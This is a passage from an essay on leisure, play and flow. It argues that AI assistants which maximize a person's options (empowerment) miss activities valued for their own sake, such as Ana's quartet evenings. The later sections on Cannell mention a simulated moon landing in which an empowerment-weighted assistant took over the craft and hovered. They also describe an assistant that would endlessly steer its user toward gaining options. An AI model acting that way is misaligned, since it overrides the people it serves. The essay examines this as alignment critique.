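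The pencil task gives weaker evidence than the sticker task. Thirteen of 19 children at play took a pencil from the wall, compared with 7 of 19 who were helping, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the search experiment, every child did the practical task before the game, so some may have just wanted a change. Task order can't explain the retrieval result, because Chu and Schulz varied it. On the first task alone, 14 of 19 children at play took the harder way, compared with 2 of 19 who were helping.

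Three-year-olds showed no clear effect. Of the 29 children, 17 chose the larger space in the practical task and 22 chose it in the game, and only 12 could say which space would be easier. They may not have understood the difference in difficulty, or they may have treated both tasks as play. Chu and Schulz also acknowledge that they told the children to play, and sometimes to play a game, so the results might partly reflect what children think those words mean.

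Children must like something about play besides the added difficulty, since few of them would choose a longer walk to the school bus. Chu and Schulz suggest that children may enjoy choosing the difficulties themselves, as we would expect from Huizinga's emphasis on freedom. They also propose that inventing problems helps people come up with new ideas and plans. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a similar proposal speculative and says it is hard to be sure that an adult playing solitaire is doing anything useful. If the proposal is right, play increases what people can do later, and an option count could include that benefit. But a child walking the spiral for the fifth time doesn't seem to be doing it for that reason.

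### Would games fill a life without needs?

In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper sings all summer and starves in winter, while the ant has stored up grain. Suits makes the Grasshopper a philosopher who dies for his principles, comes back to life and describes a Utopia to his disciple Skepticus. In Kontos's account of the argument, machines in this Utopia do all the work, nobody lacks anything, and people have solved all their problems with each other and made every scientific discovery. Labor, government and research have nothing left to achieve. The Grasshopper thinks that even art, love and friendship would lose their point, and that only games would remain, because they supply their own obstacles.

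The Grasshopper then says the lost activities would return to Utopia as games, and every trade would become a sport. One man gets bored after ten years of traveling and lying in the sun and wants to build houses, although machines can supply any house instantly. He may build them, but the Grasshopper says he is then playing a game, since he values the process and has chosen an unnecessary obstacle. Another man who wants to do science could look up the answers in a computer but prefers to work them out, like someone who does today's crossword although the solution will be in tomorrow's paper.

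The bored carpenter can have any house and go anywhere in the world, so his option count is about as high as it could be, but he has nothing worth doing. His case is a problem for anyone who wants to measure how well a life is going by its options.

Music is a difficulty for the claim that only games could fill the gap, because Ana's quartet doesn't easily fit the description of a game. Its prelusory goal would have to be the sound of Haydn in the room, which the players refuse to produce with a loudspeaker. But golfers don't care whether balls are in holes once the round is over, whereas Ana cares how Haydn sounds. She also doesn't accept a rule against loudspeakers in order to play the viola. She doesn't use a loudspeaker because she wants to play, and turning one on isn't playing.

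Suits's own view of children's games supports this objection. In *Do we need a definition of games?*, Eichberg complains that Suits calls ring-around-the-rosie a kind of dance and denies that it is a game, which Eichberg finds condescending toward children. Suits's classification also weakens the argument about Utopia, because if dancing in a ring is worth doing and isn't a game, people in Utopia could dance without playing games. They could also sing, go for walks and talk to each other.

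The Grasshopper's scientist wants to discover something already recorded in a computer, and refusing to look it up resembles playing a game. But a person who wants to understand a proof can't get a computer to understand it for her. Even if she reads the solution, asks for hints and uses every other aid she can find, she still has to think it through. Understanding requires that effort, so by Suits's definition she isn't playing a game. Huang and Ryall argue in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing* that most philosophy is a form of game-playing, and that whether it counts as one depends on the lusory attitude. That may be true of a philosopher who enjoys puzzles for their difficulty, but not of one who would gladly take a shortcut to understanding.

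Skepticus objects that not everyone is keen on games, and that people want their activities to have a purpose. In response, the Grasshopper has a vision of Utopia's downfall, in which its citizens decide that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living and turn their games back into tasks on which survival depends. Kontos agrees that freely choosing an activity isn't enough to make it meaningful. But survival isn't enough either, because people also need something to survive for. The citizens' complaint is more convincing against a life of arbitrary obstacles than against one that also includes music and friends.

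### Bostrom's solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a civilization whose technology can do practically anything physically possible. He distinguishes two ways human effort could become unnecessary. In shallow redundancy, people no longer need to work for a living but can still get fit by exercising or learn by studying. In deep redundancy, technology provides those results too. A drug could keep people fit, and direct changes to the brain could give them knowledge or skill.

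Deep redundancy weakens the objection from learning. If a machine could give Ana an understanding of the proof overnight, studying it would become an unnecessary obstacle after all. A machine could also give her the skill of a great violist, but she would still have to play if she wanted to spend the evening playing.

Bostrom argues that life in a world with nothing left to achieve could contain a great deal of pleasure, as well as rich experiences of beauty and truth. He then adds autotelic activity, meaning activity done for its own sake, because people could have the pleasure and the experiences without doing anything, and many would doubt that this was the best life available. People can do things for their own sake even when there is nothing left to achieve.

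Bostrom treats purpose as a further layer. People could give themselves artificial purposes, for example by adopting a goal they can reach only through their own efforts. If Ana's goal in golf is to sink the ball herself, no robot can do it for her. Suits relied on games to supply both worthwhile activity and a reason to make an effort. Bostrom separates the two, which leaves room for walks, songs and conversations that are worth doing without an obstacle.

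The last layer comes from people's ties to each other and to their traditions, which can give them purposes they don't have to invent. If Ana's friends want to play quartets with her in particular, a machine that played the viola part perfectly wouldn't satisfy them, so she would have a reason to join them even in a world where nobody needed a violist.

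## Flow and its measurement

Suits and Bostrom asked what would be worth doing if people had nothing left to achieve. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied people who already put great effort into activities that brought them little money or status. They described being completely absorbed in what they were doing, and he called this experience flow.

Csikszentmihalyi, in *Flow: Positive Human Behavior*, traces the idea of flow to 1944 and 1945, when he was ten and the war was destroying the world he knew. He could forget the war for hours while he played chess. He most enjoyed games against people of about his own ability, because very strong opponents weren't much fun and his mind wandered when he played weak ones.

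### What climbers and chess players described

For *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), Csikszentmihalyi and a team of graduate students studied chess players, rock climbers, people dancing to rock music, and surgeons. In the same period, the team interviewed basketball players, modern dancers and composers. Like Huizinga, Csikszentmihalyi complained that psychologists had explained what play was good for but not why people enjoy it. Other researchers mostly ignored the book at first, according to the *University of Chicago Magazine*.

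People described very different activities in similar ways. One chess player said the roof could fall in without his noticing, as long as it missed him. A science professor who climbed said on the rock he could remember only the last thirty seconds and think only five minutes ahead.

*The flow experience*, a Polish validation study from 2025, lists the nine components of Csikszentmihalyi's original model. Three describe the task: it has clear goals, it gives immediate feedback, and its difficulty matches the person's skill. The other six describe the experience. The person concentrates fully, acts without watching herself act, feels in control, stops thinking about herself, loses track of time and finds the activity rewarding in itself. When Ana's quartet is going well, she knows what she is trying to play and hears at once if she is flat. Her part is hard but playable, and she is surprised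 to find it is ten o'clock.

The feeling of control is mostly an absence of worry about losing control. Nearly every climber Csikszentmihalyi spoke to said that driving a car was more dangerous than climbing. The dangers of a cliff are real, but climbers can predict them and prepare for them gradually.

He illustrated the match between difficulty and skill with the grades that climbers give to cliffs, from 1 for a scramble to 11 for the limit of human ability. On a cliff of grade 7, someone who has never managed more than grade 4 will worry, and someone who has managed grade 6 will probably be in flow. A climber who has managed grade 10 will be bored unless they make the climb harder, for example by using only one arm. In Suits's terms, this adds an unnecessary obstacle.

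Csikszentmihalyi called flow an autotelic experience because it seems to need no goal or reward outside itself. A climber who also wrote poetry told him that climbers reach the top glad it is over but wishing it could go on forever.

An experience can be autotelic even if the activity isn't. A surgeon may be completely absorbed in an operation and enjoy it, but she operates because the patient is ill, and a surgeon who operated for the sake of flow would endanger patients. Isham and colleagues (2025) write that flow is so rewarding that people often choose an activity simply to try to enter it. If Ana played Haydn only for the absorption, and would just as happily get it from a computer game, the music would be a means to flow for her.

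### Signals at random moments

Interviews with enthusiasts reveal little about how often other people experience flow, so Csikszentmihalyi used the experience sampling method. Participants carry a device (a pager in the early studies) that signals at random moments, and after each signal they fill in a short form about what they are doing and how it feels. Claremont Graduate University's *Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi* quotes his reasoning that if one response in ten described something like flow, the person spent about 10 percent of her life in a similar state.

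The method captures ordinary hours that nobody would think to mention in an interview. It works less well for the deepest flow, because the signal interrupts the flow and a climber halfway up a cliff can't stop to fill in a form.

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 working adults for a week. They counted a moment as flow if the person reported both high challenge and high skill. By that definition, the great majority of flow occurred at work. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, reports that participants were in flow for 54 percent of their time at work, 18 percent of their leisure time and 33 percent of the time overall. Leisure included eating out, seeing friends and watching television.

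Nearly every measure of the quality of people's experience depended more on whether they were in flow than on whether they were at work. The exceptions were relaxation and motivation. According to Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, people at work were more likely to say they would rather be doing something else, even when they were in flow, while in their leisure time they were content to carry on even without flow. Researchers call this the paradox of work.

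Csikszentmihalyi thought that people were bad at using their free time. In *Flow* (1990), he argues that jobs are easier to enjoy because they come with goals, feedback, rules and challenges, while free time has no structure until someone gives it one. Among participants who lived alone and didn't go to church, Sunday morning was the lowest point of the week. By noon they had usually decided to mow the lawn, visit relatives or watch football, and they felt a sense of purpose again. Aristotle similarly said that the Spartans had free time but no training in how to use it.

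He and LeFevre also suggested that people answer by convention, saying that they want to leave work because everyone is supposed to want that.

### A second look at the paradox

The definition of flow may explain part of the result. Engeser and Baumann (2014) point out in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life* that the 1989 study didn't measure flow directly, but assumed people were in flow whenever they rated both challenge and skill above their own averages. Suppose Ana rates both from 0 to 9, and her averages for the week are 4 for challenge and 5 for skill. A difficult report at the office, which she rates 7 for both, counts as flow. A novel that keeps her up past midnight, which she rates 2 for challenge and 4 for skill, counts as apathy, the term for moments when both are below average.

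This definition also compares each person only with their own average. If challenge and skill were each above average half the time and varied independently, a quarter of anyone's week would count as flow, however dull the week was. The 1989 figures therefore mainly show that people's jobs are more demanding than their evenings, and it is not much of a paradox that people who are working hard would like to stop.

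Engeser and Baumann signaled 100 employees in Germany seven times a day for a week and received 4,504 complete answers out of a possible 4,900. Participants answered ten questions about the components of flow, and others about their mood, on scales from 1 to 7. Some of the averages were:

| Activity | Flow | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 |
| Active leisure, all kinds | 5.20 | 5.45 |
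| Creative leisure (making music, painting, gardening) | 5.72 | 5.68 |
| Sport and exercise | 5.52 | 5.67 |
| Passive leisure, all kinds | 4.33 | 5.24 |
| Resting | 4.25 | 5.31 |
| Waiting | 3.61 | 4.54 |

Flow was still slightly higher at work than in active leisure, so the 1989 result wasn't just a product of its definition. But the gap was tiny, and creative leisure scored higher than any kind of work. People were also happier and less tense in both active and passive leisure than at work, which could be enough to explain why they want to go home. Engeser and Baumann add that people who say they would rather be doing something else while at work may be thinking of a favorite hobby. Ana, at her desk, is probably comparing the report with the quartet rather than with an average evening.

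The two evenings with the same option count were spent on creative leisure and waiting. In this study, creative leisure had the highest average flow and happiness of all the activities, and waiting had the lowest. These averages come from only 87 and 37 answers, and they don't show that music would make a person who is waiting any happier. But they show that asking people about the present moment can reveal a difference that the option count leaves out.

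Engeser and Baumann also expected that flow at work would make people happier in the leisure that followed. They found no sign of this, although they could have missed a brief effect because their signals came about two hours apart. The difference in flow between work and active leisure disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much people felt was at stake. People reported more flow at work when the outcome mattered to them, but in active leisure higher stakes went with less happiness and no increase in flow. This fits Huizinga's view that play is separate from the serious business of life.

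Specialists still disagree about whether flow is more common at work or in leisure. *In the Zone or Out of Touch*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports the answers of 50 professionals and graduate students in occupational health psychology. Seventeen said work, 12 said leisure and 21 were unsure. SIOP thinks the evidence favors work, because work usually has more of the structure that supports flow.

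### Twenty-four ways to measure flow

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the "Flow" Experience*, reviewed 42 recent studies and found that they measured flow in 24 different ways. Some treated it as a matter of degree, and others as a state that a person is either in or not. If flow is a distinct state, Engeser and Baumann's average of 5.28 for work may describe many hours of ordinary concentration with little flow. Researchers also disagreed about whether flow has to be enjoyable and whether the conditions supposed to produce it are part of it.

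Confusing the conditions for flow with flow itself weakens the evidence for Csikszentmihalyi's best-known claim, that flow comes from a balance of challenge and skill. A 2015 meta-analysis by Fong, Zaleski and Leach found a moderate association between the two. But if a questionnaire includes feeling suitably challenged in its flow score, it will produce some association even if the balance doesn't lead to flow. This is like testing whether exercise makes people healthy with a health score that includes how often they exercise.

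*The flow experience* repeats this criticism of the nine components and says that researchers have been moving toward simpler models. It defines flow by three features: absorption, a sense of effortless control, and satisfaction in the activity itself. This definition leaves out goals, feedback and difficulty, so researchers can test whether these cause flow. Such tests need experiments, and *A Scoping Review of Flow Research*, which covers 252 studies published between 2000 and 2016, concludes that the field needs more experiments.

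### Flow as information

In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) propose a theory precise enough to be testable: flow rises with the mutual information between a person's means and ends, written I(M;E). M is a state, such as hitting the bullseye with a dart, that the person brings about to reach a goal. E is the outcome, such as winning a prize.

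The calculation is the same as for Ana's lamp switch, with the dart replacing the switch and the prize replacing the lamp. If she hits the bullseye half the time and wins the prize exactly when she hits it, I(M;E) is 1 bit. If the organizers instead toss a coin to decide whether she wins, I(M;E) is zero.

Most of the experiments used a simple computer game. A gray tile appears, and the player tries to press the spacebar before it disappears. She doesn't know that the tile stays for either 250 milliseconds, which is too short for almost anyone, or 750 milliseconds, which is easily long enough. This lets the experimenters set her hit rate while she believes she was slightly too slow or just in time. They also tell her how likely she is to win a small jackpot after a hit and after a miss. After 50 rounds, she rates how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive the game was.

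In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 participants, each person played two versions of the game. Hit rates ranged from 20 to 80 percent, and the chance that a hit would win the jackpot ranged from 60 to 100 percent. Flow rose with I(M;E) over the whole range. Larger winnings don't explain this. If a hit always wins and a miss never does, I(M;E) is 0.72 bits at hit rates of both 20 and 80 percent, although a player earns four times as much at the higher rate.

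The balance of challenge and skill didn't explain the result either. In the first experiment, players' ratings of whether the difficulty was right had no relation to I(M;E), and in the second, these ratings were lower when I(M;E) was higher. Players in the second experiment with a higher I(M;E) also pressed the spacebar faster and more steadily, which suggests that they were paying closer attention. When asked which version they would play again, they tended to choose the one with the higher I(M;E), but their ratings of enjoyment did not rise significantly.

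Another experiment tested whether people have to play the tile game for mutual information to affect their flow. Of 941 participants, some played and others only watched. Flow rose with the mutual information for the players but not for the observers, although a lit tile predicted the jackpot equally well for both. This supports the idea that M must be something a person brings about. A coding error lost the probabilities assigned to the players, so Melnikoff and colleagues had to calculate the mutual information from the hits and jackpots that actually occurred.

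They also predicted, more surprisingly, that penalizing some misses would increase flow. About 240 people played versions in which they hit half the tiles and earned ten cents per hit. A miss cost nothing in one version and two cents in another. In the mixed version, a miss had an even chance of costing nothing or two cents, and the color of the tile showed which. The mixed version has an I(M;E) of 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the others. Players reported the most flow in the mixed version, even though they lost no money in the version without penalties.

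In the last experiment, 397 people played the hand games Rock, Paper, Scissors and Odds vs. Evens for 50 rounds each against a computer that chose at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors can end in a win, a loss or a draw, which gives it 1.58 bits, while Odds vs. Evens has only two outcomes and 1 bit. Players found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable, although skill and effort could not help them in either game.

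Another possible explanation for the results for penalties and hand games is that players preferred three possible outcomes to two because there was more variety. In all these games, the tile or the combination of hands completely determines the outcome, so I(M;E) equals the uncertainty about the outcome. The first two experiments are better evidence because I(M;E) can change while that uncertainty stays the same. For a player who hits half the time, I(M;E) rises from 0.03 bits to 1 if a hit always wins the jackpot instead of winning it 60 percent of the time, but the jackpot is just as uncertain.

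Melnikoff and colleagues don't claim that I(M;E) is the only source of flow, and they warn that this measure depends on what a person takes her means and end to be. A tango dancer, for example, may be trying to impress her partner with each step. Ana's end is harder to identify when she plays a slow movement for its own sake. She might aim to get a difficult entry right with the others, as a striving player aims to win. But if she is just enjoying the sound, there is no obvious end to use as E.

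### How flow and empowerment differ

Melnikoff and colleagues took their idea partly from research on empowerment, which also uses mutual information. They noticed that people do absorbing things for their own sake, much as artificial agents that maximize empowerment tend to learn and explore without any reward. But I(M;E) depends on how often a person actually succeeds, whereas empowerment takes the maximum over everything the person could do.

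Suppose Ana and her neighbor play the tile game, and a hit always wins and a miss never does. Ana hits half the time, so her I(M;E) is 1 bit. Her neighbor hits 90 percent of the time and is fairly sure of winning before he presses the key, so his I(M;E) is only 0.47 bits. The link between hitting and winning is equally reliable for both players, so the most information it could carry is 1 bit for each of them, and this maximum doesn't distinguish a close contest from an easy one.

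Empowerment in the strict sense starts from a person's actions, and hitting a tile is the result of an action. Suppose a player can either try to hit the tile or let it go, and letting it go always loses. Her empowerment then depends on how reliably trying works:

| Bits | Hits 50% | Hits 80% | Hits 90% | Always hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(M;E), from actual play | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Most that the link from hitting to winning could carry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
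| Empowerment, from trying or not trying | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

As the player's hit rate rises above 50 percent, her empowerment rises and her I(M;E) falls. If someone slowed the tile down until she couldn't miss, she would have as much control as the game allows, but she would no longer learn anything from the result. The same problem arose with the practice green, where the count of options kept rising as the holes got wider. Below 50 percent the two measures agree, because a player who usually misses gains both control and information as she improves.

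Melnikoff and colleagues tested hit rates only up to 80 percent, so the last two columns extend the theory beyond their data. The theory also doesn't include a way to convert bits into an amount of flow. But the measures already diverge between 50 and 80 percent, which is within the tested range.

### Slot machines and sunshine

Flow is not enough to make leisure good, since people can also experience it while gambling. Melnikoff and colleagues use slot machines to illustrate their theory of flow. The player does not know what she will win until the symbols stop, and then she knows exactly. The researchers think this is partly why such simple devices are so engrossing, and they expect players would lose interest if the symbols were unrelated to the payout.

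It can only be part of the reason. A machine that pays one fixed prize on a tenth of its spins has an I(M;E) of 0.47 bits, and offering eight equally likely prizes instead of one would raise this to 0.77 bits. Few people lose their savings betting on coin tosses, even though a coin toss has a higher I(M;E) of 1 bit.

Absorption is close enough to compulsion that one of the four questions on the questionnaire in the first three experiments asked how addictive the game was. Answers to that question didn't group with answers to the other three, and the results were the same without it. A game can therefore be absorbing without seeming addictive, but a high immersion score doesn't show that someone is spending her time well.

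Flow is not sufficient for good leisure, as gambling shows. In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi says that gambling takes little skill and lists it among the ways people frighten themselves to escape the chaos of an unfocused mind. His 1997 article *Finding Flow* names poker, which does take skill, as a game in which flow comes easily, along with chess and tennis. Both kinds of gambler may be playing for the sake of the game. Dostoevsky, who gambled compulsively and badly needed money, swore that the main thing was the play itself. He resembles Aristotle's dice player, who neglects his house for a game that isn't worth it.

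Leisure does not require flow if Pieper is right that leisure is a receptive calm. Csikszentmihalyi writes in *Flow* that the best moments in life usually come when people stretch themselves to do something difficult, not in "the passive, receptive, relaxing times." He complains that people listen to records instead of making music, and that passive entertainment leads nowhere. The second complaint is strange from someone who admires activities that need no further reward. He means that using one's skills leads to growth, but growth is a later benefit, and an option count could include much of it.

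Engeser and Baumann's results don't support such a low opinion of passive leisure. They grouped listening to music with watching television and films, and the group scored 4.35 for flow, well below work. But people doing these activities were happier than people at work, and so were people lying on the sofa or taking a bath.

*Finding Flow* accepts that people can be happy with a rested body, warm sunshine or a serene relationship, but says this happiness depends on favorable circumstances, whereas people themselves create the happiness that follows flow. This may be a good reason not to rely on sunshine, but it doesn't make an hour in the sun less valuable. If Ana sits in the garden on a warm evening listening to the blackbirds, she has no goal and faces no challenge. The 1989 definition would classify the hour as apathy, along with her blank waiting.

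## Can an option count register leisure after all?

An hour in a sunny garden may leave Ana with exactly the options she had before, and so may an evening of quartets. If such hours are among the best in her life, an option count seems to leave out something good. The argument has four steps:

1. Some activities have final value.
2. An option-counting metric scores an action only by the options it leaves.
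3. Two actions that leave the same options therefore get the same score.
4. Two actions that leave the same options can differ in final value.

If all four steps are true, the metric omits a good. The formulas support the second step, and the third follows from it. Goal-attainment power gives a small credit for the present state, but it gives blank waiting that credit too. Ana's evenings illustrate the fourth step, since the quartet is better than blank waiting even if both leave her in the same position.

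A metric can track a good that it leaves out. A thermometer outside an ice cream shop doesn't count customers, but the owner could use it to guess how busy the day will be. An option count might rise and fall with leisure even if no term in its formula represents leisure. Someone defending the count can either deny that it leaves leisure out or argue that it tracks leisure well enough.

### Why desire has to stop somewhere

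Aristotle supports the first step in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I. He argues that people can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because the process would then go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain."

Taken literally, this looks false. Suppose Ana works to pay for the gym and goes to the gym to stay fit for work. She wants each for the sake of the other and gets both, so her desires aren't empty in the sense of being unsatisfied. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, explains why the claim appears false but thinks it is plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. Most people in Ana's position would eventually ask what the work and the gym were both for, and they couldn't answer by pointing to either one.

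Aristotle goes on to speak of a single chief good, and critics have accused him of a fallacy. Even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, the chains needn't all end in the same place, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* defends him by reading him as allowing different chains to lead to different highest ends. The case for leisure doesn't depend on this dispute, because it needs only one activity worth doing for its own sake.

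It does need an activity, though, and the argument from empty desire shows at most that *something* has final value. Aristotle says just beforehand that the end of an action may be the activity itself or something apart from it, such as a product. Showing that some ends are activities requires examples, such as seeing friends or playing Haydn. Even if only the pleasure of playing has final value, as a hedonist might object, Ana has that pleasure while she plays, so the quartet would still be a better evening than blank waiting, and the fourth step would still be true.

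### Leisure restores people

The most practical objection is that leisure gives people more options by restoring their energy. Psychologists who study recovery from work assume that effort drains people and that they recover once the demands stop. In *The Recovery Experience Questionnaire* (2007), Sabine Sonnentag and Charlotte Fritz distinguish four experiences that help: getting work off one's mind, relaxing, mastering something outside work, and choosing how to spend the time. A good evening of playing quartets could provide most of these, so active leisure can restore energy too.

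The benefits are real, but many are small or brief. In *Give Me a Break!* (2022), Albulescu and colleagues combined the results of studies on breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks left people a little more energetic and less tired, but did not reliably improve their performance overall. In *Vacation (After-) Effects on Employee Health and Well-Being* (2013), De Bloom, Geurts and Kompier followed 54 employees through summer vacations averaging 23 days. The employees' health and well-being improved quickly, peaked on the eighth day, and fell back to the starting level within a week of their return to work.

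An option count can include recovery. In the earlier example, tiredness reduced Ana's goal-attainment power by 0.15 bits. If the quartet restores her completely, it adds back all 0.15 bits. But a nap that restores her just as well adds the same amount, and so would a pill that worked in a minute. If such a pill existed, Ana would have no reason, based on the count alone, to keep her Tuesdays free for music.

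The vacation study makes the remainder easier to see. If recovery were the whole point of a vacation, there would be little reason to take 23 days, because the improvement peaks after eight days and is gone a week after the traveler gets home. Yet few people would call the last two weeks pointless, because they were good while they lasted, whether or not they helped the traveler's work afterward.

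A good evening often leaves people fresher than an empty one, so exact ties between the two are probably rare. But this objection doesn't refute the fourth step, because two evenings can be equally restorative and still differ in how good they are.

### Being able to play and playing

Another defense is that leisure is already among the options, since an assistant that counts what Ana can do will count playing the viola.

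The economist Amartya Sen calls the things a person actually does or is her *functionings*, and the functionings she could achieve her *capabilities*. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he notes that someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but the first could eat and chooses not to. If we looked only at how much they ate, we would miss this difference, which is the most important one between them.

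The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes play in her list of ten central capabilities, along with life and health. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she writes that a person who has opportunities for play can still choose a workaholic life, and she contrasts this with women who can't play because they work a full day for pay and then a second shift at home. An option count would also register that difference, which is a point in its favor.

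But an option count can't register the opposite case, where two people have the same capability and only one uses it. Suppose Ana's sister can play the viola as well as Ana, has the same free evenings and gets the same invitations, but never plays. Their option counts are equal because the metric counts only the ability to play.

Nussbaum thinks this difference matters. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she writes that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them and slept all their lives. She still wants governments to aim at capabilities for adults, because a state that made its citizens play would fail to respect their choices. This is a good reason for a government, or an assistant, to leave the decision to Ana, but it doesn't imply that the sisters' lives are equally good.

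Sen's example also shows that options can be part of what makes an activity good. Fasting is more than not eating, because it includes the choice not to eat. Ana's quartet might be a worse evening if she had no alternative, and Huizinga thought that play to order was hardly play. So a defender can fairly say that some of the value of leisure depends on options. But that part of the value is the same for Ana and her sister, who have the same alternatives. The second step survives this objection, and a defender who raises it is in fact restating that the metric counts playing as something Ana could do.

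Nussbaum's proposal also has a stopping point, which an assistant that maximizes options lacks. She asks governments to bring everyone up to a threshold for each capability, so once Ana has enough time and freedom to play, nobody has to keep adding to her options.

### Fun as a guide to gaining options

Jacob Cannell, who argues that a safe AI simply needs to empower people, thinks that fun comes from a drive to gain options. He reasons that evolution favored animals that reproduced, but humans first reproduce decades after birth, after what he estimates to be roughly a hundred billion cycles of brain activity, and no infant's brain could plan that far ahead. It could, however, pursue things that help with almost any later goal, such as knowledge, status and control over its surroundings. Cannell concludes that curiosity and much of fun, with the exception of sex, are ways of gaining empowerment,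 and that video games are so enjoyable because they stimulate this drive unusually strongly.

The best evidence that players care about gaining options comes from Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. They analyzed data from 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and tries to make new elements by combining two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, which the player can then combine with other elements. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game gave these players no outside reward.

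Brändle and colleagues measured the empowerment of an element by how many other elements it can lead to. A human leads to 83 others, such as love and a hacker, while an alien leads only to a UFO. Players were quicker to use a new element if it had many possible uses. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements, whereas a successful combination in itself made them slightly more likely to stop. The best model of their choices combined empowerment with a preference for elements they had seldom used. Empowerment had the larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.38 compared with 0.22.

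Some of this could reflect a simpler wish to find combinations that work, since a combination that fails can't lead to anything. But empowerment still helped predict what players chose when the researchers matched successful choices with other successful ones and failed choices with other failed ones, with a coefficient of 0.08.

In a further experiment, researchers removed the meaning from one version of a similar game by scrambling the pictures and giving the elements made-up names. Empowerment again predicted choices among the 97 people who played with ordinary names and pictures, but there was no sign that it did among the 98 who played the scrambled version. The scrambled group also gave up sooner, after 159 attempts on average compared with 466. People can apparently look for fruitful elements only when they can guess which ones are fruitful. Unlike the online players, both groups earned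 money for finding new elements, so this experiment is weaker evidence of what people do purely for fun.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a survival game for up to 20 minutes, without giving them a goal or showing them a score. Adults and children with higher empowerment scores got further in the game. The sample is small, and the way empowerment was scored may partly create this correlation. Each player's score was the sum of the empowerment of all the states in the game, with actions the player hadn't tried treated as giving them little control. Players who tried more things would therefore tend to score higher, whatever motivated them.

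Even if players seek options inside a game, those options are useless outside it. Nine of the online players found all 720 elements, but knowing how to make a UFO out of an alien doesn't help anyone find a job or visit a sister. A metric that scored their lives by what they could do the next day would add almost nothing for those hours. The game that Brändle and colleagues studied is therefore a good example of an activity that people pursue for its own sake and that an option count would miss.

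A critic raised a separate problem with the evolutionary part of Cannell's argument in discussion with him. The claim that fun comes from empowerment could mean that people want empowerment and have fun as a means to it, or that evolution made people want fun because having fun tended to empower their ancestors. Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second. But then people do want fun for its own sake, whatever the evolutionary reason. Similarly, people like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but they can enjoy a diet soda while knowing it provides almost none.

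Another critic compared Cannell's view to a theory by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thinks people enjoy art because they discover patterns in it that make information easier to compress. Music contains such patterns, but people also love it for other reasons, so a machine that searched only for surprising compressibility wouldn't compose the music they love. Similarly, playing quartets brings Ana friends and skills, but a search for friends and skills wouldn't necessarily lead to quartets. The objection challenged the first step by making final value look instrumental. It fails because a want can arise because it is useful and still be a want for the thing itself.

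### Always a better time to enjoy it

Cannell's main argument for empowerment, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that money, health, knowledge and friends will probably help Ana get whatever she turns out to want in twenty years. So an assistant that doesn't know her future goals can still help with nearly all of them by increasing her power to act. The further ahead it plans, the more alike the early steps of the best plans for different goals are. Cannell concludes that, over a long enough horizon, increasing Ana's empowerment amounts to serving her values, whatever they are.

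Cannell concedes that this works only for the long term. An assistant that cared only about empowerment would always choose later options over enjoyment now. If Ana were considering spending $100 on a nice meal, it would prefer her to keep the money. Cannell thinks many such cases exchange one source of options for another, because dinner with friends turns money into friendship. But he accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home trades options for pleasure. He would handle these cases by having the assistant learn people's short-term values directly.

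The concession is larger than it sounds, as a simple model shows. Suppose Ana has 30 free evenings and can spend each one either at a music course or playing quartets. An evening of playing is worth 1 at first, and every course she has taken adds 0.1 to the value of each later evening of playing. If she takes *k* courses and then plays for the remaining evenings, the total value is:

(30 − k) × (1 + 0.1k)

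If she never takes a course, the total is 30. The best plan is to take ten courses and then play for twenty evenings, for a total of 20 × 2 = 40. For the first ten evenings, an assistant that maximized her options would give her the right advice. On the eleventh, she should start to play, but the assistant would recommend another course, because a course adds to what she can do and playing doesn't. If she followed its advice to the end, she would take 30 courses and the total would be zero.

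A longer horizon doesn't help. With 100 evenings, the best plan has 45 courses. If Ana has T evenings, she should take (T − 10)/2 courses, which is always less than half. The assistant would still recommend a course every time. Cannell is right that most good plans begin by gaining options, but they don't keep doing so until the end.

Removing the end altogether makes matters worse. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that improves forever and an owner who will live forever. On any given day, she does better to wait, so if she follows that reasoning, she never drinks the wine, which defeats the purpose of having it. This is close to the desire that Aristotle called empty.

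Critics also pointed Cannell to the simulated moon landing by Du and colleagues, where an assistant that gave empowerment too much weight tended to take over and hover. Cannell answered that the game was too short. If the craft could run out of fuel and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing would be the best way to keep their options open. That is probably true, but only because so much follows from a moon landing. The same reply doesn't work for the hour in the garden, because it leads to nothing in particular.

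The objection from long horizons therefore does not refute the fourth step, which Cannell's own example of the solitary meal supports. If anything, a longer horizon makes the omission matter more, because it gives an assistant more later options to weigh against tonight.

### Putting the quartet on the list

A designer could try to avoid this problem by adding the activity to the list of goals. In the earlier calculations, a goal such as "Ana is playing" added very little to the count, because she attains it with the first note. But the designer could include a record of how long she has played in the state of the world and set a separate goal for each hour.

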